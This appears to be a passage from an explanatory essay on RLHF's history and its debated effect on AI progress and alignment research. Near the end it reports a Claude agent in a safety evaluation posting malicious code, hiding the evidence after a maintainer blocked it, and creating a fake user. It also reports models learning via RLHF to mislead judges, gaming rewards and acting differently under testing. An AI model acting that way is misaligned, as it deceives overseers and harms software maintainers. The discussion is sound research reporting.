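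By the end of their argument, Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, its share is four to eight weeks. Christiano's "few days" is an estimate of one researcher's contribution over four years, so it contradicts even Habryka's figure less than it seems to. Both men also suspected that the number of people and companies ChatGPT drew into the field mattered more than this difference in timing.

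All these numbers are guesses. They depend on whether RLHF would have arrived without this line of work and on how much it contributed to ChatGPT, and evidence can address both questions.

### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano always expected RLHF to come sooner or later. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL, had pioneered PPO, and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or "something else equally good".

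Schulman is a poor test of what would have happened without the 2017 paper. He worked at the same company as the people who had spent years getting RLHF to work on text, and he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei. Habryka suspected that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said an RLHF team elsewhere would be more convincing evidence, provided it did not exist because of Christiano.

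Such a team is hard to find. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, traces how the same circle of people produced all three chatbots of this kind in 2022. These were ChatGPT, an assistant from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, and DeepMind's Sparrow. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, led the work on Sparrow. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that he had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". Hassabis ran one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, with a long record in RL, and even in 2022 he did not regard RLHF as the obvious next step.

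Google's chatbot LaMDA, from early 2022, comes closer to an independent case. Google collected people's ratings of the chatbot's replies, but used them to filter and rank candidate replies instead of as a reward for RL. This fits Christiano's view that if the world had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that "hackier alternatives" worked just as well. It also suggests that large companies could have kept using such alternatives for some time.

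Still, RLHF is unlikely to have been delayed for long without the 2017 paper, since most of the pieces existed by 2016 and other groups were already training on human ratings of text by 2019. The paper and the team that followed it probably made RLHF arrive sooner, but nobody has measured by how much. Planning documents from Google or Meta for 2020 to 2022 would help if they showed whether anyone there intended to train language models by RL on human comparisons, and where the idea came from.

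The paper may have done harm by speeding up AI and good by giving alignment researchers a head start, but both depend on how much earlier it made RLHF arrive. If others would have had RLHF working within months, the paper did little of either. Habryka complained that people he had argued with before ChatGPT told him both that RLHF would have little commercial effect, since otherwise more capabilities researchers would be working on it, and that their own work on it was important because nobody else was likely to do it.

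### RLHF or the chat page

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to other choices: OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it much easier to access than earlier models, and released it to a public that had not noticed how far language models had come.

The clean test would take one language model, train it with and without RLHF, and offer both versions through the same web page. Four systems from 2022 and early 2023 come near to this, because they differ in both respects:

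| System | How people's judgements entered the training | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation of highly rated answers | Mainly through a developers' interface |
| text-davinci-003 | Reward model and RL | Mainly through a developers' interface |
| Bing Chat | Probably imitation of conversations, without RLHF | Chat page with web search |
| ChatGPT | Reward model and RL | Free chat page |

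text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model-written answers that people rated highest. For text-davinci-003, it trained a reward model and ran PPO, as with InstructGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. One commenter on his essay had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-002, "though much more annoying".

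RLHF may explain those impressions, but OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, including the data. The comparison also understates what human judgement contributed, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from people's ratings. It measures what a reward model and RL add to a simpler use of the same kind of feedback. In a better-controlled comparison, InstructGPT beat a model of equal size that had learned only from written examples.

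Even that result may overstate RLHF's benefit. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its labellers and then measured its success by asking labellers. Ngo first replied that this made little difference to his argument, which rested on the small InstructGPT's win over a far larger model. He later accepted that it could bring the apparent advantage "a long way down".

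There is strong evidence that the chat page contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which had the same kind of training, only a few days earlier, and it caused no comparable stir. RLHF was therefore not enough to make a language model a sensation. It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT could have succeeded without RLHF, and the main evidence on that is Bing Chat.

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka, relying on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, concluded that Microsoft had used the next best technology after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, noting that Bing Chat kept repeating itself while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, did not.

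Unlike ChatGPT, Bing Chat could also search the web, and some users planted text online for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4, a newer model. Because its training is unknown and so much else was different, Bing Chat is weak evidence about RLHF, though it did show that a chat page and a strong language model could still produce an embarrassing product.

One commenter tried to reconcile the two positions by suggesting that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones. Bad answers matter little to a user who generates five and keeps the best, but a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot has to care about them. If this is right, Christiano could be correct about average quality and Habryka correct that RLHF made release possible. The clean test described above would check this, provided the experimenters counted harmful answers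 and returning users as well as asking which answers people preferred.

### What alignment research gained

Christiano had wanted RLHF to lead to better methods of oversight. Ngo's main criticism is that, to a first approximation, these methods "never came". Anthropic, for example, handed more and more of the judging to AI systems, starting with *Constitutional AI*. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person interested only in powerful AI would have produced almost the same series of papers, from Atari to InstructGPT.

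Ngo explains how this could happen to people who meant well. Some researchers work directly on the hard parts of alignment. Others build tools that should lead to more such work, and Ngo puts Christiano's RLHF research in this group. A third group scales up language models, arguing that the tool-builders need better models to experiment on. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they make building the most powerful model available count as alignment research. Ngo argues that this is how the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

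Ngo quotes two books that record how the researchers described their aims. In Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei says that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so his team looked for present-day systems with some of the same opportunities and difficulties. Hao comments that this logic worked only if AGI was inevitable. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby calls the scaling that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Mallaby also writes that Irving, after moving to DeepMind, warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Irving argued that a system could learn enough from language alone, while Hassabis thought language had limited value without experience of the real world.

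These accounts are more about scaling than about RLHF. Mallaby was writing about GPT-2, and Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling it up. Christiano thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was about their part in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". If the 2017 paper contributed to the race, it did so by giving people who cared about safety a reason to want stronger models.

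Christiano also argued that some acceleration does no harm. If researchers avoid RLHF, people underestimate what AI systems can do, and investment stays low, then rises abruptly when they find out. Alignment researchers call the gap between what systems can do and what people think they can do an *overhang*. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when AI systems were close to being dangerous, so he wanted the last stage to be slow. Losing a week in 2018 mattered little by comparison, because few people were working on the risk then.

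Ngo replied that progress builds on earlier progress, so doing things sooner normally lets people do more later. He also noticed that safety researchers had used the overhang argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they happened to work on. One reader defended the argument as a claim about the pace of progress at a given level of ability, not the date. If AI reaches a dangerous level earlier, the world has fewer chips at that point, and the final stage goes more slowly. But ChatGPT was a powerful demonstration, and the same reader conceded that such demonstrations also attract investment in hardware, which could undo the benefit.

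Another objection, to the central part of Christiano's plan, is that companies will fix faults that spoil their products whoever else is working on them, so fixing those faults early gives nobody more time later. It may even use up years that alignment researchers could have spent on problems with no commercial value. Christiano conceded something similar in 2023. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on mid-sized versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have worked on ideas that suited small models while they waited for larger ones.

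Sam Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, defended starting with RLHF as good scientific practice. If researchers went straight to debate and the system behaved well, they couldn't tell whether the debates had helped or whether human judgements alone would have done as much. Marks also thought the results could have been far worse. Present-day AI systems could do great damage but mostly don't, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that no program can check. But RLHF is only one possible cause of this, and Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck.

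Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, had praised the team's 2020 paper on summaries. In that work, the researchers deliberately trained too hard against their reward model to see when it would fail. Yudkowsky explained to Ngo's readers that he had been happy to see researchers expect a breakdown and measure it, which was "unprecedented back then". Ngo called this a surprising and useful fact, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight.

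Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He objects more firmly to researchers defending their choices with guesses about what would otherwise have happened, because such guesses are hard to check and easy to bend towards what one already wants to do. This objection applies equally to Christiano's estimate of a few days and Habryka's estimate of weeks. Better evidence would come from cases in which researchers used RLHF to produce a failure they could not otherwise have studied, found a remedy, and saw that it still worked in more capable systems.

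### High scores and real help

RLHF also has limits, whichever account of its history is right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues, reviews these limits and separates the faults that better practice can fix from those that require a different method. Developers can replace careless judges, for example, but they need a different method when work is too difficult for people to judge, or when people want different things, which a single reward model cannot represent.

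The next year, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when judges have only a few minutes to check difficult answers in reading comprehension and programming. RLHF made the model better at convincing the judges that its answers were right, without making it better at the tasks. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had misled its judges in a similar way.

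Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, the two men described RLHF as a temporary "band-aid, not a cure". In Field's summary, they said this was because RLHF gives an AI system an incentive to score highly instead of teaching it to help people. Hinton himself said that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

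Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge during a safety evaluation. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and when a human maintainer blocked it, it hid the evidence and created a fake user to vouch for the request. The episode fits the warning about scores, but it does not show that RLHF in particular was responsible, because an agent could learn to win by any means from automatically checked tasks as well as from human ratings. The CoastRunners boat, for example, learned to go in circles with no human judge involved.

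According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in another lecture that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to suit what they think the evaluator wants. This difficulty affects human judges more directly, since a judge who sees only this behaviour may reward a system for how it acts under observation.

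Christiano had always expected trouble from the simple method, and had written in 2023 that improving RLHF was not automatically alignment research, so none of this was a recantation. But his view of how soon that trouble would matter had changed. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By then he also had a formal role in overseeing OpenAI, where he had developed the method. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) had reported in September that he would join the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

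A few days after the lectures, Christiano discussed possible remedies with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
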